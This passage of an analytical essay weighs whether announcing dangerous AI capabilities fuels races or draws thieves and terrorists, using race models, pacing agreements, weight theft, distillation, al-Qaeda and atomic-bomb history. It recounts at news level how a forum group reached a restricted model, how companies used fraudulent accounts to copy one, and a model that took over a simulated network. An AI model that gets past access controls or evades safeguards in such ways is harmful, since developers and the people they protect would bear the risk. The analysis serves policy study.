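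More generally, if there is no luck and μ is at least e + 1, publicity is more dangerous whenever

μ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e)

The published article prints a cube in place of the first square, but Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a square. At e = 0.5, the threshold is about 1.7. Publicity was safer in the earlier example with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, but at μ = 2 it would be more dangerous, with a risk of 23% compared with 19% without publicity.

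Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster. This seems closer to AI, where several companies run powerful systems and any of them could have an accident. In these races, a state's precautions slow only itself but protect both states, so it takes fewer. If both states' safety counts equally, the risk when nobody knows any capability rises from zero to 25% in a race with e = 1, μ = 3 and no luck.

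Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (m) to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. By that standard, a race to train larger models with a proven method would be fairly decisive. But the first company whose model can break into networks hasn't won permanently, because its competitors can catch up and sell similar models. The winner-take-all prize fits a system powerful enough to settle a contest between states better than it fits most dangerous-capability findings.

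An announcement might also change competitors' beliefs about how decisive the race is. If a company shows that a familiar training method has produced a feared capability, its rivals have more reason to think that extra effort on similar methods will succeed. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk in this way.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two states that must either race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost all economically relevant work) or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which can be worse than defeat. Both states race if they are nearly level and don't fear catastrophe much. A pause is rational in a wider range of conditions when it is less certain that anyone can build superintelligence.

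Their preprint, not yet peer reviewed, also finds that states become more willing to pause when they expect a loss of control to do more harm. Similarly, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that expected safety rises, or at least doesn't fall, when a disaster would harm the states more. News of a dangerous capability could therefore give a rival both a reason to race, because it shows that the technology works, and a reason to be cautious, because it shows that the technology is dangerous.

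In an online summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that the leading AI laboratories regularly published their capability results and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. Luck, customers' demands or fear of regulation could explain this. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warned readers not to change their minds too much because of any one model, including their own.

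### Missiles, satellites and secret bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases, including the "missile gap". They treat it as a race with private knowledge, in which a state that believes it is weak takes more risk. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build long-range missiles. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

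The same month, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The US government had known about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated its progress. President Eisenhower made speed a priority only after the launch, and an American satellite reached orbit four months after Sputnik. The launch had publicly shown two close competitors how close they were.

South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, completed its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop nuclear fuel exports, but no rival started a weapons programme in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a close race that secrecy kept from intensifying. Their last case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states without nuclear weapons have agreed not to build them. The gap between these states and the nuclear powers is large and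 public, so even technically able countries such as Argentina and Brazil saw little point in racing.

These cases fit the model loosely. The Americans reacted to the boast and to Sputnik mainly by spending more and moving faster, but a state in the model cannot change its capability and chooses only how careful to be. South Africa was so far behind the superpowers that it is hard to see a close race there. Countries that joined the treaty also received help with civilian nuclear technology, and those that broke it risked retaliation.

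The treaty also doesn't match what a distant laggard does in the equations. With no luck and an enmity of 0.9, a state that cannot catch the leader chooses safety of only 0.1. Publicity lowers the overall risk because the leader can now be careful and the reckless laggard never wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, describes restraint among laggards more directly. In its model, a laggard holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up, if it is not very capable or its rivalry with the leader is only moderate. But a laggard that is fairly close behind a bitter enemy cuts corners on safety.

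Regardless of the equations, the missile gap shows how vague announcements can mislead a rival. The Americans acted on a boast from an interested party and overestimated their rival tenfold or more. The claim that "an AI took over a network" could mislead competitors in a similar way if they don't hear that the network had no defenders. An independent test with a published success rate reveals more, but it is also more likely to correct a rival's mistaken belief that it is hopelessly behind.

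### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race of this kind. Participants played in pairs for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

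The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful and that each player's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players facing a maximum risk of 60% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 90%.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. The clearest was that players imitated their opponents. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. When both players had just chosen Safe, being ahead made an Unsafe choice less likely, but the evidence for this was weak. The effect was barely statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for first-round choices, and not significant in one that didn't. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead seemed to make another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

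The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that they take more risks when they fall behind. If developers behave like these players, news that a competitor has cut its safety tests may do more harm than news of what its model can do. All the players could see how the race was going, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have been more careful if they hadn't known. They also risked only their own winnings, whereas a disaster in the race models harms everyone.

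### What a single announcement changes

The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu compare worlds in which everyone has the same kind of knowledge. When one developer announces a finding, its rivals learn more about the gap between them, but the developer learns nothing new about its rivals' capabilities. Neither model covers this one-sided case, so the difference between 15% and 30% is not an estimate of the harm from one announcement.

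Developers also choose what to announce, and they are more likely to publicize a lead than a failure unless they have promised to report both. Competitors may therefore hear mostly about the areas where they are behind.

Shevlane and colleagues, citing Emery-Xu and colleagues, warn that a developer who sees a competitor's test results may cut safety to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model supports this warning most clearly when the two developers are close, since the leader then cuts safety as well. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers report only when an AI model passes a high threshold, which would hide exactly how far apart they are. That might keep close rivals from learning how close they are, but it would also let a developer far behind believe it could still win.

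Both models also treat capability as given, so they cover cuts to safety but not the extra investment that evidence of feasibility may attract. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, lets firms' resources vary. In its model, giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner in expectation, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market.

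### Pacing agreements

Competitors that want to slow down together need to know what the others are doing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. The heads of other American developers soon voiced support. Under an agreement to slow down, each company can make its restraint depend on its rivals' restraint, so information about rivals' capabilities has a use that it doesn't have in a one-off race.

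In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that develop a technology at a fixed speed until they stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the more advanced firm progresses, and disappears only when both have stopped. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where the proportional gain in profit from a further step equals the added risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

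A delay in detection weakens this incentive. Until the rival notices, the firm that stopped loses business to it and still faces the risk of disaster. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If detection is fast enough, both firms always stop eventually, although each would prefer the other to stop first.

Faster detection does not always help if the firms also distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that think their rival may be a type that never stops. At a moderate level of trust, there is an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately. Somewhat faster detection can destroy this equilibrium, because each firm then loses little by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Even faster detection restores it.

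A second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Firms "pace" when they keep exactly level with safety research, and the paper examines whether either firm would do better by breaking away.

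The answer depends on how long new models stay hidden. In this paper, a firm develops a model internally, and the model becomes visible to the firm's rival, earns money and creates risk only after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks the agreement can therefore race unseen during the lag and keep the lead it builds, even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

Suppose, for example, that a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and that the discount rate is 3. Safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and disaster arrives at a rate of 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety research. Keeping the agreement is then worth 0.400 times current profit to each firm. Breaking it is worth 0.345 times current profit if the rival notices at once, 0.400 if the rival notices after 0.61 units of time, and 0.410 if it notices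 after 1 unit. The agreement can therefore hold only if the lag is no longer than 0.61 units, which don't correspond to months or years.

Visibility makes this difference only at intermediate levels of risk. With the same numbers but a disaster rate below 0.5, firms would break the agreement even if their rivals could see it. At a rate of 1 or more, firms can keep pacing however long the lag is. Whenever there is a lag, though, pacing isn't guaranteed, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium.

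Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a third-party evaluator working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the lag by tracking models before their release. The evaluator could privately tell the other parties to the agreement whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace, leaving out the training methods and detailed scores. It would have to report regularly, even when nothing had happened. If it only occasionally announced a dangerous capability, competitors would not know whether silence meant that a company was keeping to the pace or hiding its progress.

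A single credible finding could make a race safer if it led companies to expect more danger. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, firms show more restraint when the risk of disaster is higher. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, the firms stop by technology level 3.5 at the latest, and doubling the risk at every level lowers that limit to 1.7.

But the firms in these models care about a disaster only because it would end their own profits. They would worry about a finding that a new AI system might escape its developer's control, but they might not worry about one that it can break into other people's networks. An intelligence agency could see that ability as a reason to want the system.

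## Theft, copying and the interest of malicious actors

A government that wants such a system can steal the model's weights (its trained parameters) or train its own model on the original's answers. Theft and copying make Conversion take far fewer resources than it does for a developer starting from nothing. Terrorists may have no use for a stolen or copied model, but they may take up a kind of weapon after hearing how much their enemies fear it. An announcement adds little, though, if the theft was already under way or the terrorists had already chosen their weapon.

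### Stealing the weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer monitoring it and can train away its safeguards. They need chips to run it, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a report on how developers could prevent such thefts. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 ways to attack and a range of attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. The report also set out five levels of security, so that developers and officials could agree on what "secure" meant. Sella Nevo, another co-author, told VentureBeat that within two years the models could plausibly matter a great deal for national security. About two years later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had taken over its simulated network.

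A foreign intelligence agency that already spies on every leading developer can still learn from an announcement which model to take and why it should act now. It doesn't need the announcement to know that these companies have something worth stealing. Soviet agents were reporting on the American atomic bomb project before the public knew it existed.

A large developer keeps many models, including old versions, experiments and unfinished ones. A spy who has time to copy only one of five models, and can't tell them apart, has a 20% chance of picking the one with the dangerous capability. If an announcement names that model, the spy doesn't have to guess. The announcement makes no difference to a spy who can already read the developer's internal test results.

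The timing matters because a theft may expose the spy agency's way into the network and make it unusable. Suppose the current model is worth 50 to the agency. Next year's model would be worth 100, but the developer has a 40% chance of finding and closing the way in before then. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, so the agency waits. If an announcement persuades it that the current model is worth 80, it steals the model now. It would still wait if the same news raised its estimate for next year's model above about 133 (80 / 0.6).

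Publicity is most useful to an intelligence agency that can get into a developer's network but knows little about the models inside. The best-informed agencies would gain the least from it, and they might learn of the finding anyway by intercepting a confidential report to the government.

Secrecy can also weaken protection. Contractors and business partners who don't know what a model can do have less reason to guard it carefully. Christiano similarly argued that developers protect their models poorly when they underestimate them.

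### The forum group that reached Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, outsiders without a state's resources gained access to a restricted AI model. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum got into Claude Mythos Preview on the same day Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test the model. They then used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. SiliconANGLE (2026) added that Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration.

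The group doesn't seem to have needed much skill. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group also knew something about Anthropic's past practices from information that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) explains that the members guessed the model's online address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. Anthropic said that it was investigating reported access through an outside vendor's systems, and there was no evidence that the group had affected its core systems.

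It is hard to say how much the publicity contributed, because the access and the announcement came on the same day. The members were already gathering information about unreleased models, and neither the contractor's position nor the leaked information came from the announcement. They could have learned from the news that this model was the one to look for. But Anthropic was also giving outside companies access to the model then, so there were more places from which to reach it. An evaluator who published the same finding about a model that stayed inside Anthropic would not have created those openings.

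Using a model on somebody else's servers is also less dangerous than having its weights, because the developer can cut off intruders once it finds them, though that may take a while. About two weeks after the announcement, Fortune reported that the group still had access.

RAND's report was about protecting weights, and a developer could follow all its recommendations and still have this problem. The group's members appear to have been curious, but a criminal gang could bribe a contractor in the same position. Later announcements are likely to rely on restricted release, which is only as secure as the least careful company involved.

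### Copying a model through its answers

A company can distill a model without a break-in by collecting its answers as a customer. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude on a large scale. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

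They concentrated on what Claude did best, such as programming, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced material for training a model to reason. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

All three companies were copying models that Anthropic had already released and advertised, so the campaigns came after publicity. MiniMax showed the clearest sign of responding to news. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers from an older one, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model.

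A company already set up to copy its competitors can respond in less than a day. But the release gave MiniMax both access to a model and a reason to query it. If Anthropic had only announced that an unreleased model could take over a network, MiniMax would have had nothing to copy unless it could gain access as the forum group did. A published list of test tasks might later help a distiller by showing which questions bring out the dangerous ability.

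These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused and used the episode to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was behind each campaign, partly because technical data about the accounts matched the companies' staff and equipment. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Fortune (2026) reported disagreement about which distillation is illicit and which is normal industry practice. Anthropic describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

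The number of exchanges also measures how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved. Anthropic claims that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. If so, distillation shortens Conversion considerably. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know how the same models performed without the copied answers.

According to Anthropic, distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips, so most criminals can't do it. They could still benefit later, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and anyone can run it if the copy's developer publishes the weights.

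### Whether easy theft discourages racing

Some people argue, by contrast, that better security against theft could make a race worse. Few would pay to train a model that anyone could steal. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build a very powerful system might dominate all the others, so each would have more reason to hurry. On this view, an announcement that attracted thieves would weaken the incentive to race, even as it drew attention to the benefits of winning.

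The company in the earlier example put its chance of success at 70%, with a cost of 40 and a prize of 100, so without theft it expected to make 30. If someone is certain to steal the model and the theft will destroy 60% of the prize, the company expects to make 0.7 × 40 − 40 = −12. It therefore stays out, which is consistent with the argument.

But if the company thinks theft is only 50% likely, the prize falls by 30 on average, to 70. The company then expects to make 0.7 × 70 − 40 = 9 and goes ahead. The result is the same if theft is certain but destroys only 30% of the prize. In this example, the company drops out only if it expects theft to destroy more than about 43% of the prize on average. The argument therefore holds only if developers expect theft and the first user gains little before it happens.

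Neither assumption looks safe. Given how much technology companies are spending on AI, their investors presumably don't expect thieves to take most of the value. Anthropic responded to the distillation campaigns by investing in detection and checking accounts more strictly, which makes sense if it expects to keep enough of the value to be worth defending.

The first user can also gain a great deal before anyone catches up. A company can use a lead of a few months to sign up customers. An intelligence agency that uses a new model to break into foreign networks keeps the documents it takes, even if every other agency has the model a week later.

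Even if theft discourages some companies from entering the race, it may make those that remain more reckless by narrowing the gap between them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, a team that leads by 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If a theft cuts that lead to 0.2, the team lowers its safety level to 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 80%.

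The argument also covers only developers. Someone who steals a model to attack hospitals doesn't care that the theft has made training less profitable. Better security helps against that danger, whatever its effect on the race.

### Al-Qaeda and its enemies' fears

Publicity can draw terrorists' interest even when there is no model to steal. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote to its military chief, Muhammad Atif, about chemical and biological weapons. He had been reading a book about them. He wrote that despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our ..." by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to produce.

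René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter had found the message on one of two computers he bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of 2001.

The message is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to credit his enemies. Pita and Gunaratna suggest he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half its population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag was reportedly found in Afghanistan.

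George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Osama bin Laden's 1998 declaration that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty fits either account, because it came after Cohen's broadcast but before al-Zawahiri's message. *Bin-Ladin Men Reportedly Possess Biological Weapons* (Sharaf-al-Din, 1999), published nearly six weeks before the message, described confessions in an Egyptian trial that bin Laden's followers already had such weapons. That claim remains unverified. If al-Zawahiri saw the article, it would have been one more public expression of fear.

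Al-Qaeda's leaders also had reasons of their own to want these weapons. The Jamestown Foundation says bin Laden wanted a deterrent against the United States, and suggests that frustration with a stagnant nuclear programme may have led the group to biological weapons. Mowatt-Larssen led the US government's efforts after September 2001 to find out whether al-Qaeda had such weapons. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, he argues that the leaders chose weapons for the targets they wanted to destroy, not for how easy they were to obtain, and points out that they showed little interest in crude poisons, which would have been easier.

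If Mowatt-Larssen is right, talk of easy production was not enough to interest al-Qaeda. The group also had to believe that the weapon could cause mass casualties, the danger Cohen illustrated with his bag of sugar. Al-Zawahiri's message supports this reading, because he also told Atif that these weapons were as destructive as nuclear ones. Al-Qaeda already wanted to kill large numbers of people, but publicity may have led it to give one method higher priority.

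The small programme that followed began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist working for al-Zawahiri, failed to get a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained that he had too little money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, who had only a bachelor's degree, continued the work in a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it in October 2001.

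Accounts differ on how far al-Qaeda got. Pita and Gunaratna emphasize its failure to recruit scientists who had access to dangerous cultures. According to the Deccan Herald, Mowatt-Larssen believes that al-Qaeda obtained a laboratory and deadly strains before September 2001 but had not turned them into a weapon. In both accounts, it had no usable anthrax weapon after more than two years. Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money and better equipment, also failed, having obtained only a harmless strain. The fears that al-Qaeda's enemies expressed in public had made biological weapons sound much easier to make than they were.

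News and Response therefore seem to have held for al-Qaeda, at least in part, while Conversion failed. That failure is only limited reassurance about AI, because al-Zawahiri wrote in the same message that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way forward. If an evaluator announces that a model can do some of a specialist's work, a group like his learns where to find the help it lacked. The group would still need access to the model and a way past its safeguards, and a model would not have supplied al-Qaeda with the strain or the money.

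### The drug-discovery model

In 2021 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological arms control invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new medicines, to talk about how its technology could be misused. The company's researchers had never thought about it. For their talk, they set a program that normally avoids toxic molecules to search for them instead.

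*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), published in a scientific journal, reported that an AI drug-discovery program took less than six hours to generate 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' criteria. These included the nerve agent VX, several other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the program predicted would be even more toxic.

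Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules. The later review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a program, but did not show that the molecules were as toxic as predicted.

The researchers published the idea, the speed and the number of results, but withheld the details of their method from everyone except the journal's reviewers. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive and a co-author of the paper, later said that the Swiss government laboratory that helped run the conference approved the text before the researchers submitted it. He said they had already censored themselves, and that the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. These cuts protected the details much better than the central idea, which can be stated in a sentence.

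The team published the paper mainly to warn other companies. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called it a "wake-up call" for drug developers. Filippa Lentzos, a co-author at King's, also hoped it would help policymakers. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the team later briefed the White House's science office. Ekins also lists later contact with international arms control bodies and a telephone call from the FBI.

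Critics thought the paper exaggerated the danger. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) objects that the world already has plenty of chemical weapons without AI inventing more. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) adds that known agents are easier to use than new ones because chemists already know how to make them. Brackmann, Gemünden and their colleagues worked at the Swiss laboratory, and one of them had co-written the criticized paper. They still welcomed it as a warning.

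If the critics are right, designing a molecule was not the hard part of making a chemical weapon, so the paper would have interested people who wanted one without helping them much. The possibility of misuse could have been news to drug companies, as it had been to the researchers. There were too many companies to warn each one privately, and a warning sent to all of them would probably have leaked.

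Ekins became less sure. In his later presentation, he said publishing had increased engagement with the problem, but asked whether the work should have been published at all. He recommended that scientists weigh the benefits and risks before starting such work, and plan how to share the results.

The good effects of publication are much easier to see than the bad ones. Ekins could list the briefings, invitations and news stories that followed his paper, but he probably would not have learned of a terrorist who took an interest in it. Al-Zawahiri's message became public only because a reporter happened to buy the computer that held it during a war. A shortage of similar examples is therefore weak evidence that attention hazards are rare.

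## Secrecy and disclosure in the atomic bomb race

Historians of the atomic bomb can compare what one side published or hid with what the other side did next, because many Soviet records have become available since the late 1980s. Supporters of secrecy cite the physicists who kept important results from Germany in 1940. Opponents cite the Soviet Union, which drew conclusions from American silence, stole the design of an American bomb and tested a copy in August 1949.

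### Szilard's campaign

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for England, thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, struck an atom and released two more, each of those could do the same, and the energy would multiply. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard's efforts, the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau also thought of a chain reaction in 1934.

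In December 1938 German chemists discovered that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission, and published the finding almost immediately. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer then realised independently, within about a week, that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, though nobody yet knew whether a splitting atom released enough neutrons to sustain one.

Szilard, by then in New York, asked Fermi to keep quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down a remote possibility, while Szilard wanted to treat it as real and take precautions.

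On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission, and said he would cable if they agreed to do so. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission experiments without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the Paris team published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. Fermi reluctantly asked the journal to delay their papers, and on 31 March Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. In the meantime, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists, a laboratory in Washington and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate, although Bohr doubted that anyone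 could keep important results from military experts.

Joliot-Curie refused to join the secrecy pact. He believed in open science, expected others to break such an unusual agreement, and needed credit for his work to raise money for nuclear power. Like Fermi and Bohr, he thought a bomb was many years away. His team had also seen a news release that wrongly credited the Washington laboratory with the team's discovery, so the discovery seemed to be public already.

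On 22 April 1939 the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The New York group's estimate of two had made a chain reaction look barely possible. The true figure is about 2.5. Weart traces official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to the French paper. A British physicist warned his government, three German scientists wrote to theirs, and on 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

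So News and Response held in 1939, but Timing is harder to judge. The idea of a chain reaction was already spreading, but only the Paris and New York groups were doing this difficult experiment. An agreement between them might have delayed the German programme by months, though probably not by years.

### The graphite measurements

Szilard (1940) calculated in *Divergent Chain Reaction in Systems Composed of Uranium and Carbon* that a reactor made of uranium and graphite had a good chance of working, and he asked the journal not to print the paper. The paper also gave him leverage, since Albert Einstein wrote to American officials that it would be published if the government was not interested in the research.

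A reactor needs a material called a moderator to slow neutrons down, because slow neutrons are more likely to split uranium atoms. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. A reactor also turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Separating plutonium from uranium is much easier than isolating uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can also fuel a bomb.

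In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. Later that year German physicists measured carbon's neutron absorption and got a figure that was much too high, perhaps because their graphite was impure. They gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, but the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the plant, and the Germans never had enough heavy water.

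Weart thinks that publishing the American figure for graphite could have led the Germans to take a different approach and might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord also considers graphite a surprisingly important obstacle. British scientists made the same mistake as the Germans and learned of it only when the Americans told them.

But in 1940 Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal. The Germans apparently overlooked it, though they might have paid more attention to a paper by Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize. The historian Mark Walker argues that German army officials knew purer graphite might work and chose heavy water because it seemed cheaper. If he is right, publishing the American figure would have made less difference.

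The German project had other problems. It did not try an efficient arrangement of uranium in a reactor until February 1945. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked in 1942 how much money the project needed, the physicist Werner Heisenberg named a very small sum. Secrecy may have kept the Germans from a cheaper route to plutonium, but they were unlikely to build a bomb by either route when they asked for so little money.

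In May 1940 Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, to withhold a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element that could release atomic energy, later called plutonium. Weeks later two physicists in California published the first step of the process, not realising what it was for. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, another physicist, persuade journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government help.

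Scientists in the Soviet programme took three years to notice the Californian paper, and did so only after spies had told them about plutonium. A paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, did help Soviet physicists at the time. It gave a method for calculating how much material a chain reaction needs, and Peierls had wondered whether to publish it. Two Soviet physicists used the method to calculate that a bomb would take about 10 kilograms. They recognised the paper's usefulness because they were already working on that question.

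### What Moscow learned from silence and from spies

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one too. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) quotes Flyorov's complaint in the letter that the main argument against uranium was that success would be "too good", and the American silence was evidence against that argument.

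The silence was informative because American physicists had published so much before. An AI developer that regularly reports test results would also give something away if it suddenly left out the ones on cyber attacks. It could avoid this by never publishing those results, or by reporting them on a fixed schedule with so little detail that a dangerous finding did not stand out.

Flyorov's letter may not have mattered much because Moscow already had better evidence, as The New York Review of Books pointed out in a review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD reported that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, passed on the report, which reached Moscow by October.

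The Soviet government did not act on the report at first. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says this was because German troops were advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected that the report was a trap. After further reports from spies, Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg write that this intelligence overturned the Soviet assumption that a bomb was not possible in the foreseeable future.

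The British had also sent the report to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, discovered this when he flew over to ask why nobody had replied. So a correct and detailed confidential report had sat unused in both capitals. An AI finding reported to a single official could be neglected in the same way.

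The spies soon supplied much more than the news that a bomb was possible. In 1943 they told Moscow that reactors could work without enriched uranium and would produce plutonium. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, later described in detail how to set off a plutonium bomb by implosion, using explosives to squeeze the metal from all sides. The stolen material came to 10,000 typewritten pages, according to one Soviet estimate.

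The Manhattan Project concealed its work from most of Congress, but Soviet spies learned about it. Kokotajlo mentions the concealment from Congress in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, where he predicts that a secret AI project would also fail to hide its work from its main foreign rival. He writes that the project's leaders might still prefer secrecy because publicity could lead their own government to stop them. The Soviet Union had unusually good spy networks, built on sympathy for communism, so its success doesn't show that every secret project would leak as badly.

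### Racing a German bomb that was not close

Fear that Germany would build a bomb first was a main motive for both the American and the British programmes. Yet Ord finds that the two countries did surprisingly little spying on the German programme until after the Normandy landings of June 1944. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people by then, whereas the German project probably involved about 1,000.

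British atomic scientists had learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They made no great effort to tell the Americans, who did not accept what they were told. As with the missile gap, ignorance of a rival's weakness drove the race. Credible news in 1942 of how little the Germans were doing might have made the American project less urgent.

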